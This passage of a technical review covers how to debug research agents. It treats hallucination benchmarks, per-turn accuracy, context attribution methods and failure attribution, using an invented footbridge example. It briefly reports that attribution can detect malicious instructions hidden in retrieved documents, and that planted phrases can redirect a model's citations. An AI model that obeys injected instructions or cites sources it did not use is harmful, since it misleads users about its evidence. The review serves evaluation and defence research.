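Doctor-RAG assigns one error to each failed chain. DeepHalluBench, which Zhan and colleagues built from the web pages of research agents, instead checks every claim and planned action, whether or not the final answer is right. It has four classes of error, which they call hallucinations:

- A grounding error is a claim that the relevant sources do not support.
- A noise-induced error is a failure to use important evidence that the agent retrieved.
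- An intent error is an action that departs from the question, or a condition of the question that no action addresses.
- A propagation error is a planned action that relies on an earlier false claim.

Language models first split the question into separate conditions, the plans into single actions, and the reasoning and reports into single claims. The software then checks the claims in two rounds.

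In the first round, it checks each claim in the final report against the documents cited for it, and each intermediate claim against everything the agent retrieved. It cuts the documents into chunks of 15 sentences and selects up to five relevant ones. An entailment model then estimates whether each chunk supports the claim. If its confidence is above 99% for any chunk, the claim passes. Otherwise a language model judges whether the claim is supported.

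The second round sorts the claims that failed. If a claim had a citation, the software looks for support in all the retrieved documents. A claim with support in a document that the report did not cite for it is misattributed, and a claim with no support anywhere is fabricated. For an intermediate claim, a language model looks at up to ten similar claims that passed earlier. It accepts the new claim if it is a reasonable inference from them, and otherwise counts it as fabricated. The grounding score is the share of all claims in the two failing categories:

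$$H_G = \frac{|C_{\text{fabricated}}| + |C_{\text{misattributed}}|}{|C_{\text{total}}|}.$$

"Fabricated" therefore also covers claims that the model did not entirely invent. Step 4 of the footbridge chain would count as fabricated because no document supports the claim that Lund designed the present bridge, even though the model took his name from page B.

To measure ignored evidence, the software groups similar chunks into clusters and ranks them by relevance to the question. A cluster counts as used if any of its chunks supported a claim. Each ignored cluster $c$ receives a penalty

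$$P_c = \frac{S_c \times N_c}{R_c},$$

where $S_c$ is its number of chunks, $R_c$ its rank, and $N_c$ the number of lower-ranked clusters that the agent used. Ignoring the top cluster of three chunks while using four less relevant clusters gives a penalty of $3 \times 4 / 1 = 12$. The noise score $H_N$ is the sum of the penalties divided by an approximate worst case, in which the agent ignores the most relevant clusters and uses the least relevant ones.

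The last two scores are

$$H_I = \frac{|A_{\text{deviating}}|}{|A_{\text{total}}|} + \frac{|Q_{\text{neglected}}|}{|Q_{\text{total}}|}, \qquad H_P = \frac{|A_{\text{propagated}}|}{|A_{\text{total}}|},$$

where $A$ stands for planned actions and $Q$ for conditions of the question. In the footbridge chain, the search for Lund's employer is one of two searches, so $H_P$ would be one half.

The benchmark has 100 tasks, half of which need a short answer and half a report. Zhan and colleagues ran two open-source agents on 322 questions from three existing benchmarks and kept the 25 questions from each benchmark that produced the highest error scores. They created the other 25 tasks by changing a detail in a solvable question so that it no longer had an answer. The table gives the results for six agents as percentages, except for the noise score, which runs from 0 to 1.

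| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Noise score | Deviating actions | Neglected conditions | Propagated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.28 | 0.4 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.31 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Perplexity | 9.8 | 12.2 | 0.39 | 3.1 | 18.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen | 11.5 | 11.4 | 0.24 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 15.1 | 12.6 | 0.48 | not visible | not visible | not visible |
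| Salesforce | 10.6 | 21.4 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 28.5 | 0.9 |

The agents fabricated about 10–15% of their claims and misattributed 7–21%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues chose tasks that tended to produce errors. No agent was best on every measure. OpenAI's agent neglected the fewest conditions but had the second-highest fabrication rate. Salesforce's open-source agent fabricated relatively little but often cited the wrong document.

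Salesforce's agent correctly reported no answer for 80% of the unanswerable questions, but got none of the answerable short questions right. Its success on the unanswerable ones may therefore be due more to a tendency to give up than to its reasoning.

The claim check is the best validated part of the system. It achieved 95.2% accuracy on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and 87.3% on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims. Both tests grouped claims that the evidence refutes together with claims that it does not settle, so they measure only whether the system can recognize support. No comparable benchmark exists for the other checks, and for those Zhan and colleagues relied on their audit of 20 chains. The two auditors' chance-corrected agreement before discussion was 0.83.

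### How much propagation matters

Zhan and colleagues found that only 0.2–1.8% of planned actions relied on an earlier error. They call this kind of error propagation relatively rare when they discuss the results, but they also describe it as a major cause of failure.

Both statements could be true, because a single propagated action can make a chain miss the answer, as happened in the footbridge chain. The chains in their audit averaged about 155 actions, so the measured rates would mean 0.3 to 2.7 propagated actions per chain.

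The measure may also miss some cases. It counts actions but not later claims that repeat or extend an error. The instructions for splitting text into claims also exclude speculative statements containing words like "likely" or "might". If the model had written "the designer is likely Lund", the software would have had no claim to check and might not have linked the next search to that guess.

In a second analysis, which covered three agents and included claims as well as actions, Zhan and colleagues linked two false claims if the earlier one entailed the later one. They traced these links, and the propagated actions, back to the first error in each sequence. For Gemini and OpenAI's agent, more than 57% of these first errors occurred in the first third of the chain.

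This is weaker evidence of a domino effect than it appears. One claim can entail another without having caused it, for example if both come from the same misread page. Early errors also have more time to influence later steps. Suppose that errors are equally likely at every point in a chain, and that the chance of a later step building on one is proportional to how much of the chain remains. The share of first errors in the first third would then be

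$$\int_0^{1/3} 2(1-x)\,dx = \frac{5}{9} \approx 56\%,$$

even if an early error were no more harmful to any given later step than a late one. The data are consistent with propagation being important, but showing that it causes many failures would require correcting early errors and observing whether the later ones disappear.

### A preference for early evidence

Zhan and colleagues also found that agents used far fewer of the chunks retrieved late in their research. The noise score tended to rise late in the chain, even when the documents retrieved then were more relevant to the question. They call this an anchor effect, and suggest that agents rely on their first findings and give less weight to better evidence retrieved later.

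Ignoring a late document may not always have been a mistake. An agent that already has the answer may search again only to check it, and the results may repeat what it has already found. A debugger can still use this pattern by looking for relevant late passages that no claim used. For example, if a late search in the footbridge chain had returned another page on Moe, an agent that had settled on Lund might have ignored it.

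The preference remained when Zhan and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in Salesforce's agent. In this small test of 20 questions, their measure of early use was 38.9% with GPT-4o and 39.4% with GPT-5.

They report a related preference for repeated information. Among highly relevant clusters, agents ignored 84% of small ones and 74% of large ones. Part of this gap may come from the method, because a cluster counts as used if the agent uses just one of its chunks, and large clusters have more chunks.

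### Checking each hop and each turn

Checking a chain's intermediate answers is a more direct way to find where it fails. *AgenticRAGTracer* (You, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,305 items for this purpose, built mostly with language models. The benchmark includes both final questions and the intermediate questions that lead up to them one hop at a time. For the footbridge, these could be "Who designed the present footbridge?", "Which firm employed its designer?" and then the full question. If the model answers the first question with Lund, the developer knows that the problem begins there.

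GPT-5's answers exactly matched the reference answers for only 22.6% of the questions in the hardest part. You et al. found that failures mostly came from chains that stopped before covering all the hops or continued well past them. Newer models may do better, and exact matching can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. The method also depends on knowing how a question breaks down into hops, which a developer would have to work out for a real user's question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, notes that such step-level methods appear mainly in evaluation research and are not yet widely used.

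Soudani and colleagues checked progress without splitting up the question. In their study of August 2026, they created a side branch at every turn and asked the agent for its answer to the full question, or for "no candidate" if the evidence was insufficient. The main chain then continued as if nothing had happened. Per-turn accuracy, $\mathrm{Acc}_t$, is the share of these answers at turn $t$ that are correct. Per-turn recall is the share of the relevant documents that the agent has retrieved so far:

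$$R_t = \frac{|D_g \cap D_{1:t}|}{|D_g|},$$

where $D_g$ is the set of relevant documents and $D_{1:t}$ is everything retrieved up to turn $t$.

Together, the two measures help distinguish retrieval errors from reasoning errors. If recall stays low, the problem is probably in the queries, the retriever or the reasoning behind the queries. If recall is high but the answer stays wrong, the model is probably mishandling the evidence. If a correct answer later becomes wrong, something between those two points misled the model. Suppose the footbridge question has three relevant documents: page A, a page on Moe's employer and a page on that firm's founding. Recall would be one third after both the first and second searches, so the developer would know to look at what happened between them.

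Most of the seven agents came close to their final accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus after several turns, and only GLM-4.7 and Tongyi DeepResearch kept improving gradually. Two other agents, ReAct and WebWeaver, used the same language model and retriever. Their final recall was similar, at 60.9% and 64.9%, but ReAct answered 35.7% of the questions correctly and WebWeaver 47.8%. This suggests that much of the difference in accuracy came from how they used the evidence, although average recall doesn't show whether each agent had found the documents each question required.

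The side branches could affect the measurement because their prompt might encourage guessing. It told the agent that it had reached its maximum context length and asked for its most likely answer, and some agents needed stronger instructions to comply. A correct answer at turn 8 may therefore be a guess that the agent was right to keep checking.

### Automatic step checkers

Reading every step by hand is slow, so developers would like a program to flag the bad ones. One option is an entailment model, which takes a passage and a claim and estimates whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Zhan and colleagues measured how their entailment model's accuracy varied with its confidence, using subsets of FEVER and SciFact-Open. The numbers of claims are in brackets.

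| Checker | FEVER | SciFact-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, confidence 0.99–1.00 | 98.5% (261) | 90.1% (111) |
| Entailment model, confidence 0.95–0.99 | 86.0% (93) | 71.4% (42) |
| Entailment model, confidence 0.90–0.95 | 68.0% (25) | 84.6% (13) |
| Language model alone | 93.3% (659) | 85.9% (279) |
| Entailment model first, then language model | 94.0% (659) | 86.2% (279) |

Combining the two classified about five more claims correctly on FEVER and one more on SciFact-Open, too few to establish a real gain in accuracy. The clearer benefit was that the entailment model settled about 40% of the claims without a call to the more expensive language model.

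Even a check this accurate would make many mistakes on a long chain. Zhan and colleagues counted about 286 claims per chain in their audit. The full check would misjudge about 14 of them at its FEVER accuracy of 95.2%, and about 36 at its SciFact-Open accuracy of 87.3%. At the agents' fabrication rates, about 28 to 43 claims per chain would be fabricated. An automatic flag is therefore a reason to read a step, but it does not prove that the step is wrong.

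The result of an entailment check also depends on how the software words the claim. "The designer is Lund" doesn't identify the bridge, so the software must expand it before checking. Page B does not support "Lund designed the present footbridge at Ellerby Lock", but it does support the same sentence without "present", so leaving out that word would make the check miss the error. Even with perfect wording, an entailment model would accept the later claim that Lund worked for Nordbro, because the claim is true and the only mistake is treating it as relevant.

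Process reward models score the steps of a chain instead of comparing a claim with a passage. Developers train them on examples of good and bad steps and use them mainly to train other models. Unlike the outcome reward in Search-R1, a process reward can penalize a bad query in a chain that still reached the right answer.

Labels for individual steps are expensive to write by hand. One alternative is to let a model continue from a step $K$ times and use the share of continuations that reach the right answer:

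$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{\text{number of correct final answers}}{K}.$$

This score measures how promising the position is, not whether the step is correct. A wrong thought can score well if the model usually corrects it later, and a correct one can score badly if the remaining hops are hard. A sharp drop from one step to the next is more informative than a single score. In the footbridge chain, the score would probably fall at step 4, because few continuations that begin with Lund would return to Moe.

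Accuracy figures for process reward models on search chains are hard to find. *Process vs. Outcome Reward* (2025) compares the two kinds of reward for training search agents, and measures results by exact match and word overlap with reference answers on five question-answering benchmarks. Those scores show whether training helped, but not how often the reward model judged a step correctly. Before using such a model for debugging, a developer could test it on chains with known errors, such as those Pothuru and colleagues made by altering documents.

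## Which retrieved passage a statement rests on

An entailment check can show that page B does not support the claim that Lund designed the present footbridge, but it can't show whether the model got Lund's name from that page. A developer debugging a chain usually needs to know both.

A statement has *citation support* when the cited passage contains the same claim. *Source attribution* means finding which retrieved passage caused the model to make the statement. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call the first corroborative attribution and the second contributive attribution.

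A cited passage can support a statement without being the reason the model made it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that says so. The model may have known this from training and picked the document afterwards because it agreed. The reverse happens in step 4 of the footbridge chain, where the model based its statement on a misreading of page B. A search for supporting passages would miss that page because it doesn't support the statement.

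A citation described as "faithful" may not have influenced the statement it supports, because papers define the word differently. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and influenced it. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses the word for support alone, and reports that the share of supported citations rose from 0.45 to 0.58 when the model saw 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400. This result does not show what caused the model to make those statements.

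### Citations added after the fact

Some systems write the answer first and then search for documents to cite. Those citations can't show what the model used, because the documents were not in its context when it wrote. When the model cites as it writes, the citation may name the source it used, but this isn't guaranteed.

Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a model Cohere trained to cite documents, by having it answer questions from five passages. They then copied a cited phrase, typically two to four tokens long, into a different document and ran the model again. If the citation moved to the altered document, they took this as a sign that the model was matching words rather than reporting which document it had used. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had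 already cited it for something else.

These figures lack a comparison with citation rates when nothing is planted. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added one when they repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The comparison completely changes the result for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere. On one dataset, the model cited all 69 such passages before the planting and 58 after it.

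When Khan and Bhuyan planted four words in an uncited passage, the citation moved to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 2.9% on one based on web pages. The comparison rate for uncited passages is zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original context. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still in the context.

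The rates are far below 57%, but the studies used different models, and Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the planted phrase reappeared. Neither study directly measures how many ordinary citations name the wrong source. The article on Ledger may well have been the source of the original answer. The tests show that a few matching words can determine which passage is cited.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1 and two other search agents trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. The training did not make their citations noticeably harder to redirect, though a change of less than about seven percentage points could have gone undetected. The agents received fixed passages and could not search, so the result covers how they cite, not how they behave over a whole chain.

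### Leaving passages out

Causal methods keep a statement's wording fixed, change which passages are in the context, and compute the probability of that wording each time. This takes one pass through the model per version of the context, without generating new text. These methods do not rely on the model's own citations.

Let $v(S)$ be the probability of the statement when the context contains only the passages in the set $S$. The following probabilities of naming Lund at step 4 of the footbridge chain are invented, as is the chain.

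| Passages in the context | Probability that step 4 names Lund |
|---|---|
| Pages A and B | 0.80 |
| Page A only | 0.10 |
| Page B only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

The simplest method is leave-one-out. With $N$ as the set of all passages, the score of passage $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Page B scores $0.80 - 0.10 = 0.70$ and page A scores $0.80 - 0.95 = -0.15$, so page B was the main cause of the mistake. Page A's negative score means that it made the mistake less likely, but its influence was too small to change the outcome.

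Leave-one-out measures each passage only against a context that contains all the others. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, imagines adding the passages to an empty context one at a time and averages a passage's effect over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of passages, $\pi$ is an order and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of passages that come before $i$ in it. If page B comes first, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.95. If it comes second, it raises it from 0.10 to 0.80. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.65 and 0.70, or 0.675. Page A's is the average of −0.20 and −0.15, or −0.175.

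The two Shapley values sum to 0.50, which equals the increase in probability from the two pages together, from 0.30 to 0.80. Leave-one-out scores need not sum to the total increase, and here they sum to 0.55. The two methods nearly agree because each page's effect depends little on whether the other is present.

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values disagree sharply when passages are redundant. Suppose the search had returned page B and a copy of it, page C, but not page A, and that the probability of Lund is 0.95 with either page or both, and 0.30 with neither. Removing one page doesn't change the probability while the other remains, so both pages get a leave-one-out score of zero. A developer might conclude that the model had made up the name. Each page has a Shapley value of 0.325, which correctly shows that the pages mattered and divides the credit equally between them.

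Leave-one-out overstates each passage's contribution when a statement needs two passages together. If the statement's probability is 0.90 with both passages and 0.10 otherwise, each passage scores 0.80, twice its Shapley value of 0.40. For debugging, this matters less than understating the contribution would, since both passages were necessary.

Exact Shapley values require the probability for every subset of passages, so ten passages need 1,024 model runs. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) considers the exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. Grouping near-identical passages and removing each group as a whole also addresses redundancy, with less computation.

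How the software removes a passage can also affect the score, because deletion makes the context shorter. *IG-Search* (2026) tested two ways to measure the value of each search during training, deleting the retrieved documents and replacing them with random ones. Agents trained with random replacements averaged 0.430, against 0.403 with deletion, and most of the gap came from questions that needed several searches. This is only indirect evidence about attribution, but an important score may be worth checking with both kinds of removal.

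### Fitting a simple model to random removals

ContextCite estimates the effect of many passages without testing each one separately. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset of the sources, giving each an even chance of staying.
3. Compute the probability $p$ of the original statement with only that subset in the context.
4. Repeat, for example 32 times.
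5. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the statement from which sources were present.

The fitted model, called a surrogate, has the form

$$\log\frac{p(z)}{1-p(z)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if source $i$ stayed and 0 if not. The weight $w_i$ is the source's attribution score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-odds because a probability cannot go below 0 or above 1, whereas a weighted sum can take any value.

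The weights are fitted with LASSO, a form of regression that pushes small weights to exactly zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98.

In the footbridge example, an ordinary regression without LASSO, fitted to all four versions of the context, gives page B a weight of about 3.69 and page A a weight of about −1.45. Including page B therefore multiplies the odds of naming Lund by about 40, and including page A divides them by a little more than 4. With two passages, each weight averages the same two comparisons as the passage's Shapley value, but measures them in log-odds. With more passages, regression and Shapley values weight the subsets differently.

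A linear surrogate cannot fully describe redundant passages, because a weighted sum cannot express that either one is enough. The same regression gives page B and its copy equal weights, but it predicts a probability of about 0.53 when both are absent, while the true value is 0.30. Testing the surrogate on a few removals it was not fitted to would reveal the problem.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two for question answering and one for news summarization. They measured how far the statement's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. With only 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and text similarity.

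Cohen-Wang and colleagues also combined attribution with a check for support. They gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had contributed most to its answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model detected its own errors better this way than when it reread the full context. In the footbridge error, attribution would find page B, and a support check would then show that the page concerns the old bridge. Attribution can also expose deliberate manipulation. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

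Later methods mostly aim to reduce computation. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) describes AttriBoT as approximating leave-one-out by reusing computation on unchanged text, testing large blocks before small ones, and using a smaller model in place of the original. The paper itself studies how few model calls are needed to approximate all leave-one-out scores at once. TracLLM searches a long context for the parts that matter to the output and scores those.

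Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared several of these methods in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. Using Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, they measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing context. The correlation was 0.87 for ContextCite, 0.76 for AttriBoT, 0.71 for TracLLM and 0.12 for TokenShapley, which scores individual tokens. This measure favours ContextCite because it is close to what ContextCite optimizes. They therefore also tested whether a model could answer correctly with only the top-ranked passages, and whether it failed without them. TracLLM did best on these two tests combined in seven of nine settings.

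### When the model already knows the fact

A passage can also be redundant with what the model learned in training. Removing the passage may then leave the output unchanged, in which case it gets a low score even though it is relevant and true.

Trinh and colleagues trained three models on cybersecurity documents and then gave them passages from the same documents as context. The scores of the three methods that use the response's probability (ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM) shifted downwards after the training. The ranking of the passages also changed. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical.

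They also adapted the methods to predict whether each passage contained knowledge from the training documents or new information. Half the passages were of each kind, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the best method was right 52% of the time. The methods were not built for this task, and the adaptation may have been poor.

Trinh and colleagues treat the low scores as a failure of attribution, but the scores can also be correct if they are read only as measuring whether the model needed this passage to make this statement. If the probability with no passages, $v(\emptyset)$, is high, the model could have made the statement from memory. If it is low and every leave-one-out score is also low, redundant passages are a more likely explanation. In the footbridge example, $v(\emptyset)$ is 0.30, so the model had some tendency to name Lund before it read either page.

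### Attention and gradients

A language model uses attention to combine information from earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight. Summing the weights on a passage's tokens and averaging over all heads and layers gives an attribution score for the passage, which takes only a single forward pass. The gradient can also be used for attribution. It measures how much the statement's log-probability would change if the numbers representing a passage's tokens changed slightly, and it requires one forward and one backward pass.

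Both methods require access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely offer. Their accuracy also varies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that averaged attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. AT2, a later method from members of the same group, uses removal experiments to learn how much weight to give each attention head. It therefore needs these compute-intensive experiments only once per model rather than once per statement.

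The table compares the methods for one statement and ten passages.

| Method | Cost | Can show that a passage made the statement less likely | With two identical passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 passes | Yes | Both can score zero |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 passes | Yes | They share the credit |
| ContextCite | 32 passes or more | Yes | Both can receive credit, but the fit is worse |
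| Averaged attention | 1 pass | No | Depends on which copy the model attends to |
| Size of the gradient | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | No | Can be low for both |

The third column matters in the footbridge case because the model may attend strongly to page A while processing the text about the two bridges, and the high attention score would then make page A look like a cause of the wrong name.

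### Carrying attribution back along the chain

A passage can determine a chain's answer only through a thought or a query, without being cited. Suppose a developer deletes page B from the context of the last model call in the footbridge chain but keeps steps 4 to 6. The answer "1902" would remain about as probable as before, because step 6 contains that year. Page B would therefore score close to zero, even though the error began there.

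Deleting page B before step 4 and letting the model continue would give a very different result. Suppose 90% of chains that name Lund at step 4 end in 1902, and no other chains do. The deletion would lower the chance of answering 1902 from $0.80 \times 0.90 = 0.72$ to $0.10 \times 0.90 = 0.09$. The first test measures page B's direct effect on the final call, and this one measures its total effect on the chain.

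Repeating the attribution backwards can recover the indirect effects without rerunning the chain. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) starts from a phrase in the answer and scores every earlier message. It keeps up to three of the highest-scoring messages and repeats the process to find what each of those depended on. If a message is a tool result, the method moves to the request that produced it. It stops at messages from the user or the developer, or after eight levels.

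In the footbridge chain, the method would trace "1902" to the result in step 6, then to the message with the query about Lund's employer, and then to the search results in step 3. It works on whole messages, so separating page A from page B would depend on its scores for individual sentences.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,970 phrases from 685 conversations in which agents used tools, mostly for customer service. On the larger of two datasets, ordinary attribution with averaged attention or AT2 found 18% of the original sources on average, while the backward search found 87%. The backward search was less accurate at identifying the route. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 40% to 63% for the links between messages and 31% to 40% for the exact text within messages.

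The high recall does not prove that the method finds causes. Language models wrote the reference answers, and on that dataset small open models traced conversations that GPT-4.1 had generated. Even a version that used only text similarity, not a model's internals, found 76.5% of the sources when it searched backwards and 39.8% when it did not, so much of the gain came from following the conversation step by step. That may be enough for many debugging tasks, since a developer often only needs to know where a wrong name or number entered the chain.

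Tang and colleagues give a worst case of $k^{d}$ attribution calls for $k$ branches and $d$ levels, or 6,561 with their settings. The actual number should be much lower because the method does not expand the same message twice, and conversations in the larger dataset averaged about 27 messages.

Other work applies the same idea to different units. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) scores how much each part of the written reasoning depends on earlier parts. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) combines direct effects with effects that pass through reasoning tokens, in models that read both images and text. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) compares leave-one-out with a measure of how much a later action's probability changes when each step first enters the chain. In Shapley terms, the second measure uses only the order in which steps arrive, so it gives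 all the credit to the first of two identical passages.

Having a language model read the whole trace and name the source of the error takes much less computation. *TRACE* (2026) does this in one call, but it relies on the agent to mention the documents behind each decision in its reasoning. The thought "the designer is Lund" cites no document, and when a thought does cite one, that citation could be as misleading as any other. In systems with several agents, a citation can also go wrong when one agent rewrites another's findings. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tried replacing the rewritten findings with the original snippets.

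### When a deletion changes the next search

None of the methods that score fixed text can show what the model would have searched for without a given passage. Finding out requires a replay, in which the agent continues from the point where the passage was deleted.

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) tested the effect of deleting retrieved documents on a large scale. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions with at most four searches each. They deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, kept all earlier steps and reran the rest of the chain. They then combined the changes in answer quality, the number of relevant documents the next query found, and the number of turns.

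For one question, the agent had to find the party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who had passed bills on global warming. It first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The agent could then use her name in its next search.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared each document's effect on the chain with its usefulness to a model that read only that document and the question. Across 23,322 deletions, the two were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026. About 36% of the documents helped the chain but not the model that read them alone. The researchers note that this figure is not separate evidence, because only 3.3% of documents helped the model that read them alone, so two unrelated measures would produce almost the same percentage.

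Noise could also explain part of the result, because any change to the context can alter an agent's later steps, whatever the deleted passage contained. The typical deletion had no effect, and on average answers improved slightly when a document was missing. Comparing each deletion with a change that removes no content, such as reordering the documents, would help separate the effect of losing a passage from the effect of altering the context.

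Their explanation is that such passages matter because they supply names for the next query. Names that were more common in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant documents. The comparison does not appear to exclude names already in the question, which the agent might have searched for anyway.

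This kind of test requires many replays. The study needed about 25 per chain even though no chain had more than four searches, and a chain with 30 searches and ten passages per search could need 300. A developer could instead trace the wrong statement backwards with a method that takes less compute, then rerun the chain only to test deleting the few passages it identifies.

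## Finding the step that caused the failure

Source attribution can trace Lund's name to page B of the footbridge chain, but page B is accurate and the model misread it. A developer therefore also needs *failure attribution*, which means finding the step that caused the chain to fail. In a system with several agents, this also identifies the responsible agent, the one that acted at that step.

An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out. An early bad decision may have no visible effect until many steps later.

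### Which step counts as decisive

The decisive step is the earliest wrong step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, express this as a formula. Let $\Omega(\tau)$ be 1 if the chain $\tau$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let $\mathcal{R}(\tau,t,a'_t)$ be the chain that results from replacing step $t$ with a correct version $a'_t$ and rerunning everything after it. For a failed chain, the decisive step is

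$$t^{*} = \min\{t \mid \Omega(\mathcal{R}(\tau,t,a'_t)) = 1\}.$$

(The paper's printed formula has the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round, but its algorithm uses them as here.)

In the footbridge chain, changing step 4 to "the designer is Moe" would probably lead to the answer 1987. Changing step 5 to a query about Moe's employer would probably also lead to it, but step 4 comes first.

The first error in a chain is not always the decisive one. If the query in step 2 had misspelt "Ellerby" but the search had still returned the same two pages, step 2 would contain the first error and step 4 the decisive one. Real traces contain many errors, some of them minor. TRAIL, a collection of 148 traces by Deshpande and colleagues, has 841 annotated errors, or about 5.7 per trace. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of them, and about 44% of that group had a low impact.

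The first visible symptom can also mislead. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, agents had to find the region with the highest infant-formula sales in a company's data for the first quarter of 2024. At step 2, one agent fetched a file with the wrong date. The code then failed to run at step 6, and evidence that the file was wrong emerged only at step 11. One small model, Qwen3-8B, identified the code error at step 6 as the cause.

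The model may also have a last chance to recover, long after the decisive step. In the footbridge chain, this was step 7, where the model could have gone back to page A instead of answering.

TraceElephant (Chen et al.) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. It counts a mistake as recoverable only if a later component has the explicit job of catching it. If that component misses the mistake, the step where it does so becomes the decisive one. Without this restriction, no step before the answer in the footbridge chain could be decisive, because the model could have reread page A at any time.

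The footbridge chain has no such component, so the label stays at step 4. Suppose a developer adds a step 8, in which a checker must compare the answer with the question and the sources, and the checker approves 1902. Under TraceElephant's rule, step 8 is now the decisive step, although steps 1 to 7 have not changed.

Even without a checker, people could disagree about which step was decisive. The question asks about the present footbridge, but the thought in step 1 and the query in step 2 both leave out "present". With that word in the query, the search might have returned only page A, and Lund would not have been an option. Someone who counts the omission as an error could therefore call step 1 decisive.

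| Notion | Definition | Footbridge chain | With a checker at step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First error | The earliest step that contains a mistake | 4 (or 1) | 4 (or 1) |
| Decisive step | The earliest wrong step whose correction would have led to success | 4 (or 1) | 4 (or 1) |
| First visible symptom | The earliest step that looks wrong to someone who knows the right answer but has not reread the sources | 7 | 7 |
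| Last chance to recover | The last step at which the system could still have avoided the wrong answer | 7 | 8 |
| TraceElephant's label | The earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable, allowing for later checkers | 4 (or 1) | 8 |

The choice between steps 4 and 8 affects what the developer repairs. A developer who picks step 4 would try to improve how the model reads search results, while one who picks step 8 would try to improve the checker, which might then catch other errors too. A developer can also record both steps. A benchmark that accepts only one answer needs a rule for choosing between them, and a debugger that follows a different rule will score lower even when its diagnosis is reasonable.

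### Three ways to read a trace

The simplest automatic method is to give a language model the whole trace and have it identify the decisive step. This needs only one call, and the model can take into account how later steps used earlier ones. But the trace has to fit in the context window, and Deshpande and colleagues found that accuracy was lower for longer traces on TRAIL, where the task was to find every error. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a location accuracy of 55% on the question-answering traces and 24% on the software-repair traces. Its accuracy on location and error type together was only 18% and 5%, respectively.

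In step-by-step reading, the model receives one step at a time, along with the earlier ones, and stops at the first step it judges to be at fault. Each judgment is easier, but the chance of a false alarm grows with each step. If the model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, it has only a 38% chance of reaching a decisive step at position 20 without stopping too early. It also judges each step without the later ones, so it can't tell whether the chain recovered.

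Binary search prompts the model to pick the half of the trace that contains the decisive step, then repeats the prompt on that half. A trace of 100 steps needs about seven prompts. After a wrong reply, the search discards the half that contains the step and never returns to it. If each reply is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, all seven will be right only 48% of the time.

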